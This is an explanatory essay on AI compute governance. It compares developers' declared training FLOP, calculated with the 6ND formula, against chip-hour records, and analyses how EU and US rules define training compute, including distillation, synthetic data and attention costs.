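# Reconciling Hardware-Metered Compute with Developers' Declared Training FLOP

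## The two figures being compared, and why regulators want both

Some AI laws impose extra duties on developers who train a model using more than a set number of arithmetic operations. The threshold is 10^25 operations in the European Union and 10^26 in American rules. The developer reports how many operations the training used, usually by calculating the number from the size of the model and the amount of training data. This is the *declared compute*. Records from the chips that did the work give a second number, the *metered compute*. The two rarely match, even when everybody is honest. Reconciliation means accounting for the difference, item by item, so that a regulator can tell an ordinary gap from a false report.

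### What the numbers count

An AI model of the kind these laws cover is a very large set of numbers, its *parameters*, arranged in a fixed structure, its *architecture*. To train the model, software feeds it text as *tokens*, each a word or part of a word. The model predicts the next token, and the software shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction, repeating this for trillions of tokens. The whole process is called a *training run*, and it takes weeks or months on thousands of *accelerator chips*, processors that carry out huge numbers of multiplications at once. Most of these chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), and most of the GPUs come from NVIDIA.

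Nearly all of the work consists of multiplying and adding numbers that computers store in "floating-point" form, roughly a digital version of scientific notation. One such multiplication or addition is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. FLOP is a quantity, like kilometres. FLOP/s, operations per second, is a speed. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give a worked case: NVIDIA's A100 chip can perform 312 trillion FLOP per second, so one A100 running for a week performs about 1.9×10^20 FLOP. At that pace a single chip would need about a thousand years to reach the European line. (Their sum assumes that the chip runs flat out all week, which no chip does in practice. Much of the trouble with metered compute starts there.)

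### Why the law counts operations

Lawmakers use training compute as a stand-in for danger because nobody knows how to measure danger directly before a model exists. Researchers have found that a model's prediction error falls steadily as its training compute grows, a pattern described by scaling laws, and better prediction tends to bring broader capabilities. Heim and Koessler add that a developer can estimate the figure before training begins, that the calculation costs almost nothing, and that an outsider such as a cloud company can check it without seeing how the model works. They also note that compute tracks cost, so the burden of regulation falls mainly on firms that can afford it.

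Heim and Koessler treat a compute threshold only as a first filter. It picks out models that deserve a closer look, and tests of those models should then determine which precautions the developer has to take. They concede that compute is a crude proxy for capability and a cruder one for risk. Algorithms also improve each year, so the same number of operations produces a more capable model in 2026 than it did in 2023. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) go further in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. They argue that the link between compute and capability has weakened because developers now gain a good deal from techniques applied after the main training phase or while the model is answering questions. They still recommend a threshold, but a higher one of 10^26 FLOP, which they think would make the European rule cover frontier models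 and exclude older ones.

Under Article 51(2) of the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model that took more than 10^25 FLOP to train "shall be presumed to have high impact capabilities". Its provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that the model will meet it. The provider must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. In the United States, Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California adopted the same threshold in its frontier AI law later that year. The laws do not all count the same operations, which matters a great deal for any training run near a threshold.

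The incentive problem arises for training runs near the 10^25 FLOP threshold. A provider at 9.9×10^24 FLOP avoids the presumption of systemic risk that applies to a provider at 1.01×10^25, although no one could tell their models apart by that difference in compute. A low figure doesn't guarantee escape, because the Commission can still classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk on other grounds. But it still helps the provider, and Erben and colleagues list under-reporting first among the ways a provider might avoid its obligations.

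### Who produces each figure

The declared figure normally begins as an *architecture-based estimate*. The developer multiplies the number of parameters by the number of training tokens and by six, the approximate number of operations per parameter per token. The developer can do this before the run starts and can assign every FLOP to a particular stage of training. But the regulator has to rely on the developer for the model's design and the size of its dataset, which developers like to keep secret.

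Metered compute starts from a count of *chip-hours*. One chip-hour is one accelerator chip allocated for one hour, whether or not it is busy. A *hardware-based estimate* multiplies the number of chips by the time they ran, their peak speed, and their utilization, which is the fraction of peak speed they achieved. This method counts everything the chips did, whatever the training technique, and reveals less about the model, but chip-hours alone do not show what the work was for.

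Each method is strong roughly where the other is weak, and Erben and colleagues recommend that regulators require both. A developer who wants to understate the declared figure must then lower the hardware figure to match, along with the training time, the chip count and anything else already disclosed. They acknowledge that a developer who supplies both estimates can falsify both, in which case comparing them will not expose the fraud. They also note that honest estimates by the two methods can differ by as much as a factor of two, so a large understatement could pass as an ordinary discrepancy.

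This is why the hardware figure should come from a source other than the developer. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) found that, as of spring 2026, the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom all relied on figures reported by developers and had no independent technical means of checking them.

### From Shavit's proposal to the chips of December 2026

The idea of checking a training run from the chips outward took its first detailed form in a paper by Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Chinchilla was a language model from the laboratory DeepMind). Shavit imagined two parties, a Prover who trains models and a Verifier who wants assurance that no run broke the rules, and took nuclear inspections as a precedent. The scheme works like this:

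1. Firmware on each chip, the low-level software that controls it, occasionally saves a snapshot of whatever part of the model sits in the chip's memory.
2. The developer keeps a transcript of every run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model.
3. Inspectors examine a random sample of chips. For each snapshot, the developer must produce the transcript that accounts for it, and the two sides check that retraining from the transcript would really have led to that snapshot.
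4. Governments track chips from the factory onward, so that nobody can assemble a cluster that the inspectors do not know about.

This design has no FLOP counter. Total training compute is one of several things a verifier could work out by monitoring a run, along with the kind of data the developer used and the share of training by reinforcement learning. Shavit presented the scheme as a set of open problems, did not suggest that anyone could build it immediately, and pointed out that many of the hundreds of thousands of chips already sold lacked the security features it would need.

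Later work came closer to describing an actual meter. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a report on a workshop of specialists in hardware security, machine learning and policy, described chips that could issue trustworthy reports of how much compute was used without exposing the developer's secrets. It also listed the obstacles, chiefly tampering, privacy and the variety of chips and networks. Erben and colleagues (2025) wrote more bluntly that the technology required for end-to-end monitoring of the kind Shavit proposed "is not available yet".

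Ansari's April 2026 survey sorts 20 hardware mechanisms by readiness and classes on-chip metering as "requires R&D", meaning engineers find it plausible but have no working prototype. There are three proposed designs. One places thousands of small security circuits across the chip, each drawing down an allowance as the chip computes. Another encloses the chip with a separate "guarantee processor" that monitors everything going in and out. The cheapest would reuse the performance counters already in NVIDIA's H100. These counters track FLOP, but engineers built them for debugging, and firmware can access them. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop full on-chip mechanisms and another four years to deploy them widely enough. On that schedule, a programme that began today would reach sufficient deployment between 2032 and 2034.

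Since then, chips have come close, in a narrow sense, to producing logs for a regulator. NVIDIA runs a monitoring service, Fleet Intelligence, for the owners of its data-centre GPUs. NVIDIA first described the service as optional, customer-installed and read-only, and stressed that its GPUs contain no hardware tracking technology. On 30 November 2026 it announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that rent out GPUs) outside the United States to use the tool, so that they can verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the agency that enforces American export controls. The service already covers more than 100,000 GPUs. According to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), the company has given no start date for the requirement.

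A government agency, then, will be able to audit records about AI chips, but its interest is in where the chips are. American interest in chip tracking comes from concern about smuggling. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers moved more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. The amount of training a chip has done is a separate matter, and Fleet Intelligence does not report it. NVIDIA's *Data Collection Rationale* lists what the service collects: serial numbers, clock speeds, power draw, cumulative energy, and the share of cycles in which the tensor cores (the circuits that do most of the multiplication in training) are active. An analyst could make a rough FLOP estimate from these readings, but the list includes no FLOP total and nothing that identifies the model being trained. The readings also reach NVIDIA through a software agent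 on the host machine rather than directly from the chip.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) presents a way to check declared work using the electric current that a GPU draws, measured outside the chip rather than by the chip itself. The method tests whether the work is training or something permitted, so it complements a count of FLOP but does not replace one.

Two proposals from November 2026 rely on company records instead. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) proposes that AI companies regularly publish reports on how they use their compute and that outside auditors verify them. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) specify that the underlying database would record each workload's GPU-hours, chip type, purpose and model. Both proposals aim to slow AI development, a much larger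 goal than policing a threshold, but such a database would also work very well for policing one. Dean and Larsen acknowledge that a determined cheater could defeat their basic version, and argue that further auditing measures could limit the error to about 6%.

As far as public documents show, no chip on sale in December 2026 produces a FLOP log for a regulator. Cloud companies already record how many chips of each type a customer rented, and for how long, for billing, and Ansari rates this source as deployable now. For now, metered compute means chip-hours from such records, which someone must then convert to FLOP.

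### The example run

An invented training run gives these quantities something to act on. The model has 150 billion parameters and uses all of them on every token. (Some models use only a fraction at a time.) The developer trains it on 10 trillion tokens and declares

6 × (150 × 10^9) × (10 × 10^12) = 9.0×10^24 FLOP.

Each chip has a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP/s, close to that of an H100 in the 16-bit number format common in training. The chips' log records 7.8 million chip-hours, equivalent to 5,000 chips running for 65 days. The log divides these chip-hours as follows.

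| What the chips were doing | Chip-hours |
|---|---|
| Productive training: steps that led to the released model | 6.25 million |
| Redone steps: training repeated after a failure forced a return to an earlier saved state | 0.25 million |
| Abandoned branch: training whose resulting weights (parameters) are not in the released model | 0.60 million |
| Evaluations: tests of the model's performance | 0.40 million |
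| Idle: allocated to the run but doing nothing | 0.30 million |
| **Total** | **7.80 million** |

The declared total falls 10% short of the European threshold, a gap well inside the 30% error that the European Commission's guidelines allow in such estimates. The log gives only an upper bound. If the chips had run at peak speed for all 7.8 million logged chip-hours, the total would be 7.8 million × 3,600 seconds × 10^15 FLOP/s, or about 2.8×10^25 FLOP, nearly three times the threshold. But they were idle for 300,000 of those hours, ran below peak for the rest, and did some work that a regulator might reasonably leave out. Even if every number in the log and the declaration is accurate, it remains unclear whether the run crossed 10^25 FLOP.

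## What counts as training compute under the law

Whether the example run crossed 10^25 FLOP depends on the legal definition of training compute as well as on how much computation the chips performed. The definition has to specify which of the logged work counts. It also has to cover work on chips that never appear in the log, such as when the developer has another model write some of the training text. The European definition addresses these questions in some detail, while the American ones barely address them.

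### The European rule

Article 51(2) of the AI Act counts the "cumulative amount of computation used for" a model's training, but no article of the Act explains "cumulative". The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, but left this provision unchanged. The threshold is still 10^25 FLOP in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, the Commission's copy of the law as it stood on 27 July 2026. The Commission can change the number without a new Act, and Article 51(3) requires it to do so when technical progress makes the number obsolete.

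The AI Act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the front of the law, guide interpretation but impose no duties. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 111*, training compute includes computation for activities "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model prior to deployment". Its examples are pre-training, the long main phase of training on general data; fine-tuning, shorter training that adapts the model to particular uses; and synthetic data generation, in which a model writes text for use in training. Computation after release, such as answering users' questions, falls outside this description.

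An annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (July 2025) sets out what counts as training compute. The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission enforces this part of the Act and has said it will base its enforcement on the guidelines, so in practice they define training compute. As of May 2026, the Commission's download page, *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), listed no amended version.

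Under the guidelines, providers should generally "account for all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities". This differs slightly from the recital, which depends on what the developer intended. Suppose a developer spends a month generating synthetic data to improve a model, then finds that the data is useless and deletes it. Under the guidelines, the developer may leave out that compute because it did not contribute to the model's capabilities, even though the developer intended it to.

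The annex then settles several harder cases in favour of counting:

- **Parameter updates.** Any computation that contributes directly to changing the model's parameters counts. That covers fine-tuning as well as the main run.
- **Private synthetic data.** If the model learns from synthetic data that the public cannot access, the provider must count the forward passes that produced the data. (A forward pass is one run of a model over some text to get its predictions. A backward pass then works out how each parameter should change.) Rejected samples count too. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it must count all 100, because it needed all 100 to find the best 10.
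- **Inherited weights.** A developer may start from the weights of an existing model, or merge several models into one. It then has to add the compute that went into training those weights.

It also lists work that a provider may leave out:

- generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible, because such data may be impossible to tell apart from everything else that is public;
- purely diagnostic work such as evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave);
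- work that helps only through what people learned from it, such as exploratory research;
- training a *parent model* for *distillation*, a technique in which a developer trains a smaller model, the *student*, on the outputs of a larger one;
- training auxiliary models, for instance a reward model, which scores the main model's answers during reinforcement learning;
- recomputation, in which chips repeat part of the forward pass to save memory.

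The Commission presents these as examples and expects the list to change. Redone steps and abandoned branches are not on either list, so a provider has to apply the general rule to them. The guidelines also require providers to count every operation equally, whatever its numerical precision, so an 8-bit operation counts as much as a 16-bit one even though a chip can do the 8-bit operation faster.

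A provider can therefore have two correct figures for the same model. For ordinary general-purpose models, the European Commission defines "training compute" as the compute that contributes directly to parameter updates. To determine whether a model presents systemic risk, the provider must use a broader cumulative figure that also includes the compute used to generate private synthetic data, among other things. If the example run used a lot of private synthetic data, the developer could truthfully document 9.0×10^24 FLOP of parameter updates while its cumulative total was above 10^25. Anyone comparing a declared figure with a chip log should first find out which definition the developer used.

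### When a European provider must produce a figure

As a rule of thumb, a model counts as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. The example run is well above that threshold. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation that covers the computational resources used in training. They must give it on request to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Providers of open-source models are exempt unless the model presents systemic risk.

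A provider must submit a notification if its model's training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the amended Act, shows that the notification must still include the information needed to demonstrate that the model meets the requirement, meaning that it is over the threshold. A provider that believes its model is under the threshold has nothing to send. This is awkward for enforcement because the figures most worth checking are those just below 10^25, and the developer doesn't have to submit them unless somebody asks.

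Article 53(5) of the Act allows the Commission to make the counting method more uniform. The Commission may adopt delegated acts (a form of secondary rule) that set out how to measure and calculate the items in the technical documentation, with the aim of making them "comparable and verifiable". A method adopted this way would be legally binding, unlike the guidelines.

Companies that modify somebody else's model face lighter rules. Say a company takes an open model trained with 3×10^25 FLOP and adds 5×10^24 of its own. Because inherited weights count, the modified model's cumulative total is 3.5×10^25 FLOP, which is far above the threshold. But under the European Commission's guidelines, a company becomes a provider through modification only if it uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. A third would be 10^25 FLOP here, and the company used half of that, so it has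 none of a provider's obligations.

### The American thresholds

American rules give much less guidance on what to count. Executive Order 14110 applied to models trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations", with a lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. It did not explain which activities belonged in the total. Companies had to tell the government about their training plans, how they protected the model's weights, and the results of their safety tests. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report each cluster's computing power in FLOP/s. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule to turn these duties into quarterly reports, but it had not finalized the rule when President Trump revoked the order.

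California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, keeps the phrase "integer or floating-point operations" and the 10^26 threshold. It adds that the total includes the original training run and any "subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier model. The statute does not mention synthetic data, distillation, recomputation or failed runs, and it does not require anyone to report a FLOP total. The total only determines who is a "frontier developer", and the heavier duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply to those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Anyone reconciling metered compute under the California law would therefore have to compare it with the developer's implied claim that it is or is not above 10^26, because there would be no declared figure.

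New York's legislature paid more attention to distillation. The RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025, covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million, and any model distilled from one of these at a compute cost above $5 million. Governor Hochul signed the act that December on the understanding that the legislature would amend it to follow California's law more closely, so the June wording is best read as an example of how a statute can deal with distillation, not as the final law. Like SB 53, that version used the FLOP number to decide who was covered but did not require developers to report it.

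The American ambiguities do not matter for the example run, because the upper bound from its log, 2.8×10^25 FLOP, is little more than a quarter of the American threshold. Under European law the run is a borderline case, and whether it crosses the threshold could depend on how training compute is defined.

### How much of the work should count

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI companies, argues for a narrow count in its *Issue Brief*. It reasons that if compute is a proxy for capability, the total should exclude operations that do not make the finished model more capable. Recomputation is the clearest example. If two developers train identical models on identical data but one is short of memory, that developer performs more operations and ends up with the same model. A count that included recomputation would rank the two models differently for no reason related to risk.

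The Forum applies the same test to discarded branches, reasoning that information from them "is not explicitly included in the final model". It would treat several models as one only if they were trained together at some stage. A chatbot and a separately trained safety filter would therefore have separate totals, even if every user's question passes through both. The Forum would also accept shortcuts in the calculation that together change the total by less than 5%.

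Erben and colleagues recommend a similar approach but are stricter about exclusions. They would count all computation that contributes directly to parameter updates in the deployed model and allow exclusions only under stated criteria, so a doubtful item would count until someone showed that it should be excluded. They acknowledge that few AI companies publish how they divide their compute, and that much of the guidance rests on general lessons and informal conversations with employees.

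They also identify a development that complicates their own test. A growing share of the work behind a model consists of forward passes alone, as models generate training data for other models or learn from their own attempts. The parameters change only after an attempt is generated, when the developer trains on it. Someone applying the test strictly could therefore leave out most of the compute used in reinforcement learning, which nobody seems to want. The European guidelines avoid this by explicitly counting the forward passes used to generate private synthetic data.

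*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) argues that a threshold gives developers a reason to make their models appear to use less compute. If the rules count only part of the work, developers will shift work to the part left out. The paper concludes that a developer should count all compute used upstream of the final system, including data preparation, parent models, recomputation and discarded branches. The count would include multiplications by zero, which occur when developers switch off parts of a network during training. In theory the model does not need these operations, but the chips perform them anyway, and the technique that produces them often improves the model.

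The main example is DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model famous for a training budget of about $6 million. DeepSeek produced it partly by distilling a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, and the $6 million did not include the cost of training R1.

Under the proposal, developers could leave out openly available resources they obtained for free, because records of how others made them are patchy and everyone has access to them anyway. They could also leave out work done only to reduce risks to society, such as filtering images of child abuse out of the data or testing for national security dangers. Counting this work would give a developer near the threshold a reason to do less of it. Casper and colleagues would require a justification that an auditor can check, to stop developers from labelling ordinary improvements as safety work.

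The best objection to the broad count is that it can make a weak model look powerful. Suppose a developer trains a model with 1 billion parameters, small enough for a phone, on 1 trillion tokens. That training takes about 6×10^21 FLOP. If the model's parent took 4.5×10^25 FLOP, the broad count gives the phone model a total about 7,500 times the compute of its own training, which puts it well above the European threshold. If the developer makes twenty such students from the same parent, the parent's training compute is counted in each student's total.

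But the narrow count fails on the Forum's own terms. If the total is supposed to stand in for capability, a distilled student's own FLOP are a poor guide, because the student learned from a model trained with far more compute. The argument about discarded branches is also weaker than it looks, because a developer who trains five versions and releases the best has used the other four to choose it. The European rule on the 100 samples follows the same reasoning, and it is hard to see why selecting among models should be so different from selecting among paragraphs.

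At least in Europe, a count that is too high is easier to correct than one that is too low. If the count is too high, the provider can notify the Commission and argue under Article 52(2) that the model exceptionally presents no systemic risk. If it is too low, the Commission can still designate the model, but it has to notice the model first. This favours a count that is somewhat too broad, provided that the Commission handles those arguments quickly enough to spare makers of small distilled models a long procedure.

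Attribution is a harder problem for the broad count. A laboratory may use one research programme for six models, and no obvious rule divides the programme's compute among them. Casper and colleagues admit that such grey areas will remain. They propose an itemized report in which the developer describes each activity, states whether it relied on open resources or served only to reduce risk, and shows the calculation behind its compute. This would be useful under any definition, because a regulator who disagrees with the developer about parent models could add one line and recalculate instead of starting again, as they would have to with a single total.

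The table compares how the rules and proposals treat the same activities. "Not mentioned" means a developer would have to argue from the general wording.

| Activity | European Commission guidelines | California SB 53 | Frontier Model Forum | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main training run | Counted | Counted | Counted | Counted |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Counted | Counted | Not singled out | Counted, unless only to reduce risks |
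| Generating private synthetic data, including rejected samples | Counted | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Counted |
| Generating public synthetic data | Not counted | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not counted if free and already available; possible exception for the developer's own recent releases |
| Earlier training of weights the developer builds on | Counted | Counted | Counted where models are combined and trained further | Counted, unless the weights were openly available |
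| Training a parent model for distillation | Not counted | Not mentioned | Not counted | Counted |
| Training a reward model | Not counted | Not mentioned | Not counted if trained separately | Counted |
| Evaluations | Not counted | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Counted, unless only to reduce risks |
| Recomputation | Not counted | Not mentioned | Not counted | Counted |
| Abandoned branches | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not counted | Counted |
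| Exploratory research | Not counted if it yields only lessons for people | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Grey area, to be itemized |

The broad count is closer to metered compute in one respect. Chips record recomputation and multiplications by zero, so a developer who counts them has less to subtract from the log. But the broad count also includes work from other projects, other years and sometimes other companies' chips, none of which appears in the log of a single training run.

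### A distilled model under each definition

A variant of the example run shows how much can depend on these choices. The student is the same 150-billion-parameter model, and its own training on 10 trillion tokens still takes 9.0×10^24 FLOP. The developer now also has a private parent model with 500 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens. Training the parent took

6 × (500 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 4.5×10^25 FLOP.

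A forward pass alone takes about two operations per parameter per token, a third of the compute needed to train on that token. So the parent model uses about 10^24 FLOP for each trillion tokens it processes or generates.

Suppose the parent model generates 4 trillion tokens, and the developer keeps the better half, which makes up a fifth of the student's training data. Generating the text takes 4.0×10^24 FLOP. Under the European guidelines, the developer excludes the parent's training but counts all the generation, including the rejected text, which brings the student's total to 1.3×10^25 FLOP and puts it over the threshold. Under the Forum's approach, the parent is a separate model, and the brief doesn't address data generation, so the student's total would probably stay at 9.0×10^24. The broad count also includes the parent's training, for a total of 5.8×10^25.

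Suppose the developer does exactly the same work and then puts the synthetic text on a public website. Because the data is now publicly accessible, the developer may leave out the compute used to generate it, and the European total falls back to 9.0×10^24 FLOP even though the model is unchanged. To address this kind of manoeuvre, Casper and colleagues suggest that regulators might still count resources that the developer itself released shortly before the model's development began, for example within six months. The European guidelines contain no such exception. A developer may well prefer to keep valuable data secret, but a company just above the threshold would at least consider publishing it.

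Distillation can also work without any new text. The student trains on ordinary data and learns to match the parent's probabilities for each next token, which carry more information than the single correct answer. The parent has to process all 10 trillion tokens, which takes 10^25 FLOP, as much as the entire European threshold. The guidelines do not clearly settle whether this compute counts. The exclusion for distillation covers only the compute used to train the parent. The rule on synthetic data covers forward passes that generate data, and a list of probabilities may or may not be data in that sense. Counting the compute seems the better reading, because the student's parameters change in response to the parent's probabilities at every step. On that reading, the European total is 1.9×10^25 FLOP.

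Finally, the developer could make the student by removing the less useful parts of the parent and training what remains on ordinary text. The student then inherits weights from the parent, and the guidelines require the developer to count the compute that trained those weights. The total is 5.4×10^25 FLOP.

| How the developer uses the parent | European guidelines | Broad count |
|---|---|---|
| Parent writes 4 trillion tokens; data stays private | 1.3×10^25 | 5.8×10^25 |
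| Parent writes the same tokens; developer publishes them | 9.0×10^24 | 5.8×10^25, with the exception for recent releases |
| Parent supplies probabilities for all 10 trillion tokens | 1.9×10^25, if its forward passes count | 6.4×10^25 |
| Parent supplies the starting weights | 5.4×10^25 | 5.4×10^25 |

The European results differ by a factor of six, although each student draws on the same parent. The count is harder to settle when a developer removes parts of the parent and also trains the result on the parent's outputs. The rule on inherited weights includes the parent's training, but the exclusion for distillation omits it, and the guidelines do not establish which prevails. The case for counting it is stronger because the new model contains the inherited weights.

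Casper and colleagues credited the consultation draft of the Commission's guidelines with counting the compute used to train parent models. The final version excludes it. One defence of the change is that the parent, at 4.5×10^25 FLOP, would be subject to the systemic risk rules in its own right, so adding its training compute to each student's total would regulate the same computation repeatedly.

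That defence works only if the law covers the parent model, which a developer may never release. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that companies cannot assume that models kept in-house are outside the Act. The European Commission partly supports that view, since it holds that a company can place a model on the market by using it for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others. Generating training data for a commercial student model might qualify. If it does not, a developer can keep a parent of any size in-house without counting its training compute in any total it has to declare.

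## Calculating declared FLOP from parameters and tokens

A developer has to calculate the FLOP for each piece of work the law counts. For the main training run, nearly everyone uses the approximation C ≈ 6ND, where C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The example run's declared figure also comes from this formula, which Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) derived in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. It works well for an ordinary text model trained on fairly short texts. In other cases it can be wrong by a few percent to a factor of more than a hundred, usually because someone has used the wrong N or D.

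### Where the six comes from

Most of a language model's parameters sit in grids called weight matrices. The model represents each token as a list of numbers, and each layer multiplies that list by its matrices to produce a new list. For example, a matrix that turns three numbers into two has six parameters. To apply it, the chip multiplies each parameter by one of the inputs and adds the product to a running total. That is two operations per parameter, so a forward pass through a model with N parameters takes about 2N operations per token.

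Chips usually carry out the multiplication and the addition as a single fused instruction, so counting instructions gives half the number of operations. Epoch AI is a research group that keeps a database of AI models, and its counting rules, *Estimation*, treat the pair as two operations because chip makers do the same when they state peak speeds. A declared figure has to follow the same convention, or the counting method alone will make it differ from the hardware figure by a factor of two.

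The backward pass costs twice as much as the forward pass because the software needs two results from every matrix. It works out how the error would change with each parameter, so that it can adjust the parameters, and how the error would change with each of the layer's inputs, so that it can pass the signal back to the layer before. Each calculation takes another 2 operations per parameter. For the example run, the sums are:

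- forward: 2 × (1.5×10^11) × 10^13 = 3.0×10^24 FLOP
- backward: 4 × (1.5×10^11) × 10^13 = 6.0×10^24 FLOP
- total: 6 × (1.5×10^11) × 10^13 = 9.0×10^24 FLOP

The shortcut leaves out minor operations such as rescaling the numbers between layers, which Erben and colleagues consider too small to matter. It also doesn't specify which parameters to count in N. Kaplan and colleagues left out the embeddings, the tables that convert between tokens and the model's internal lists of numbers, while the European Commission uses the total number of parameters. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) shows that Kaplan's method lowers the parameter count by 93.5% for a model with 5 million parameters, but by 8.4% for one with 900 million. At 150 billion, the difference is probably one or two percent.

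### Long texts

The formula counts only operations that involve a parameter. But transformers, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, also compare each token with the earlier tokens in the same text. This step, called *attention*, multiplies the numbers that represent the tokens by each other, so the FLOP it needs per token depends on the length of the text.

Kaplan and colleagues put the cost of these comparisons, in a forward pass, at 2 × layers × text length × width per token. The width is how many numbers represent each token. A standard transformer has about 12 × layers × width² parameters, so the layers cancel out:

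attention cost ÷ parameter cost = text length ÷ (12 × width).

The ratio is the same for the backward pass. Suppose the example model has 83 layers and a width of 12,288, which gives about 150 billion parameters. Attention then adds 5.6% to the shortcut's total on texts of 8,192 tokens and 89% on texts of 131,072 tokens.

Erben and colleagues checked the shortcut against a detailed count for Llama 3.1 405B. The shortcut gives 3.8×10^25 FLOP, about 6% below the detailed count of 4.06×10^25. Most of the training used sequences of about 8,000 tokens, and only about 5% used sequences of 131,000. Based on this, they recommend the shortcut in most cases. They would want a more detailed formula if training moved mainly to sequences of more than 100,000 tokens, or if the hardware-based estimate differed greatly from the shortcut's result.

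An error of 6% hardly matters for Llama, which is far above the European threshold on either count. It matters more for the example run. If 5% of its tokens came from texts of 131,072 tokens and the rest from texts of 8,192, the average length would be 14,336 tokens and attention would add 9.7%. The total would be 9.9×10^24 FLOP, just under the threshold. But Epoch AI's formula for an attention layer gives twice as many FLOP as Kaplan's, because it assumes that each token is compared with the whole text. A language model compares each token only with those before it, which on average make up half the text. By Epoch AI's formula, attention would add 19% and the total would be 1.1×10^25 FLOP, just over the threshold. Whether the chips perform the unneeded half of the comparisons depends on the software, so a developer this close to the threshold should state which convention it used.

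The Commission's guidelines appear to contain a mistake in their test for when 6ND applies. They offer the formula for "some dense large language models", and a footnote defines a model as large if its number of parameters is significantly greater than one twelfth of the text length. Kaplan and colleagues applied that test to the model's width. For a text of 131,072 tokens, one twelfth is 10,923. The example model's width barely exceeds that, which indicates that attention takes a lot of compute. Its parameter count is more than ten million times the threshold, and practically any language model's count would also far exceed it, so the Commission's version of the test can't identify models for which attention matters.

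The problem is growing as models are built to handle longer texts. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes models built for texts of a million tokens. At that length, ordinary attention in the example model would take nearly seven times as much compute as all the work that involves parameters. Designers therefore have good reason to look for forms of attention that use less compute, and each new form needs its own FLOP formula.

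### Which parameters and which tokens

In a *mixture-of-experts* model, many of the parameters belong to separate blocks, called experts, and only a few experts process each token. The others do no arithmetic for that token, so N should include only the *active parameters*. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), a survey of language models, reports that DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for any one token. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) reports 14.8 trillion tokens for the main training phase. Using active parameters gives 3.3×10^24 FLOP, a third of the European threshold, whereas using total parameters would give 6.0×10^25, six times the threshold. The Commission defines the formula's parameter count as the total, which is safe only because it limits the formula to dense models, those that use every parameter on every token.

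*Frozen parameters* are ones that the developer deliberately leaves unchanged while training others. Freezing them saves less than one might expect. The chips still run the forward pass through them, and the error signal usually still has to travel back through them to reach the parameters that are learning. Only the calculation of how to adjust them drops out, so a frozen parameter costs 4 operations per token instead of 6. (If every trainable part comes after the frozen part, the signal can stop early and the cost falls to 2.)

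Suppose the developer of the example run freezes the finished model, adds 5 billion new parameters so that it can handle images, and trains on another trillion tokens. Erben and colleagues would count 4 operations per token for each of the 155 billion parameters and 2 more for each of the 5 billion that change, for a total of 6.3×10^23 FLOP. A developer who counted only the parameters that change would get 3.0×10^22, about a twentieth of that. Researchers also overcount. *When Does Reasoning Help Entity Disambiguation?* (2026) counts the full 6 operations per token for every parameter, adapters included, in models fine-tuned through small add-on modules called LoRA adapters.

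D is the number of tokens the model processes during training, which can be far larger than the dataset. The European Commission gives the example of a model with 2.6 billion parameters trained on the same 61 billion tokens 164 times, for about 10 trillion tokens in total. Its training compute is roughly 1.5×10^23 FLOP, enough to suggest that it is a general-purpose model. Someone who used the dataset size for D would get 9.5×10^20 FLOP and conclude that the law did not apply. D also includes tokens the model processes but isn't trained to predict. In fine-tuning, developers often train a model only on the answers, but the question tokens still count because the model has to process them.

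### Images and sound

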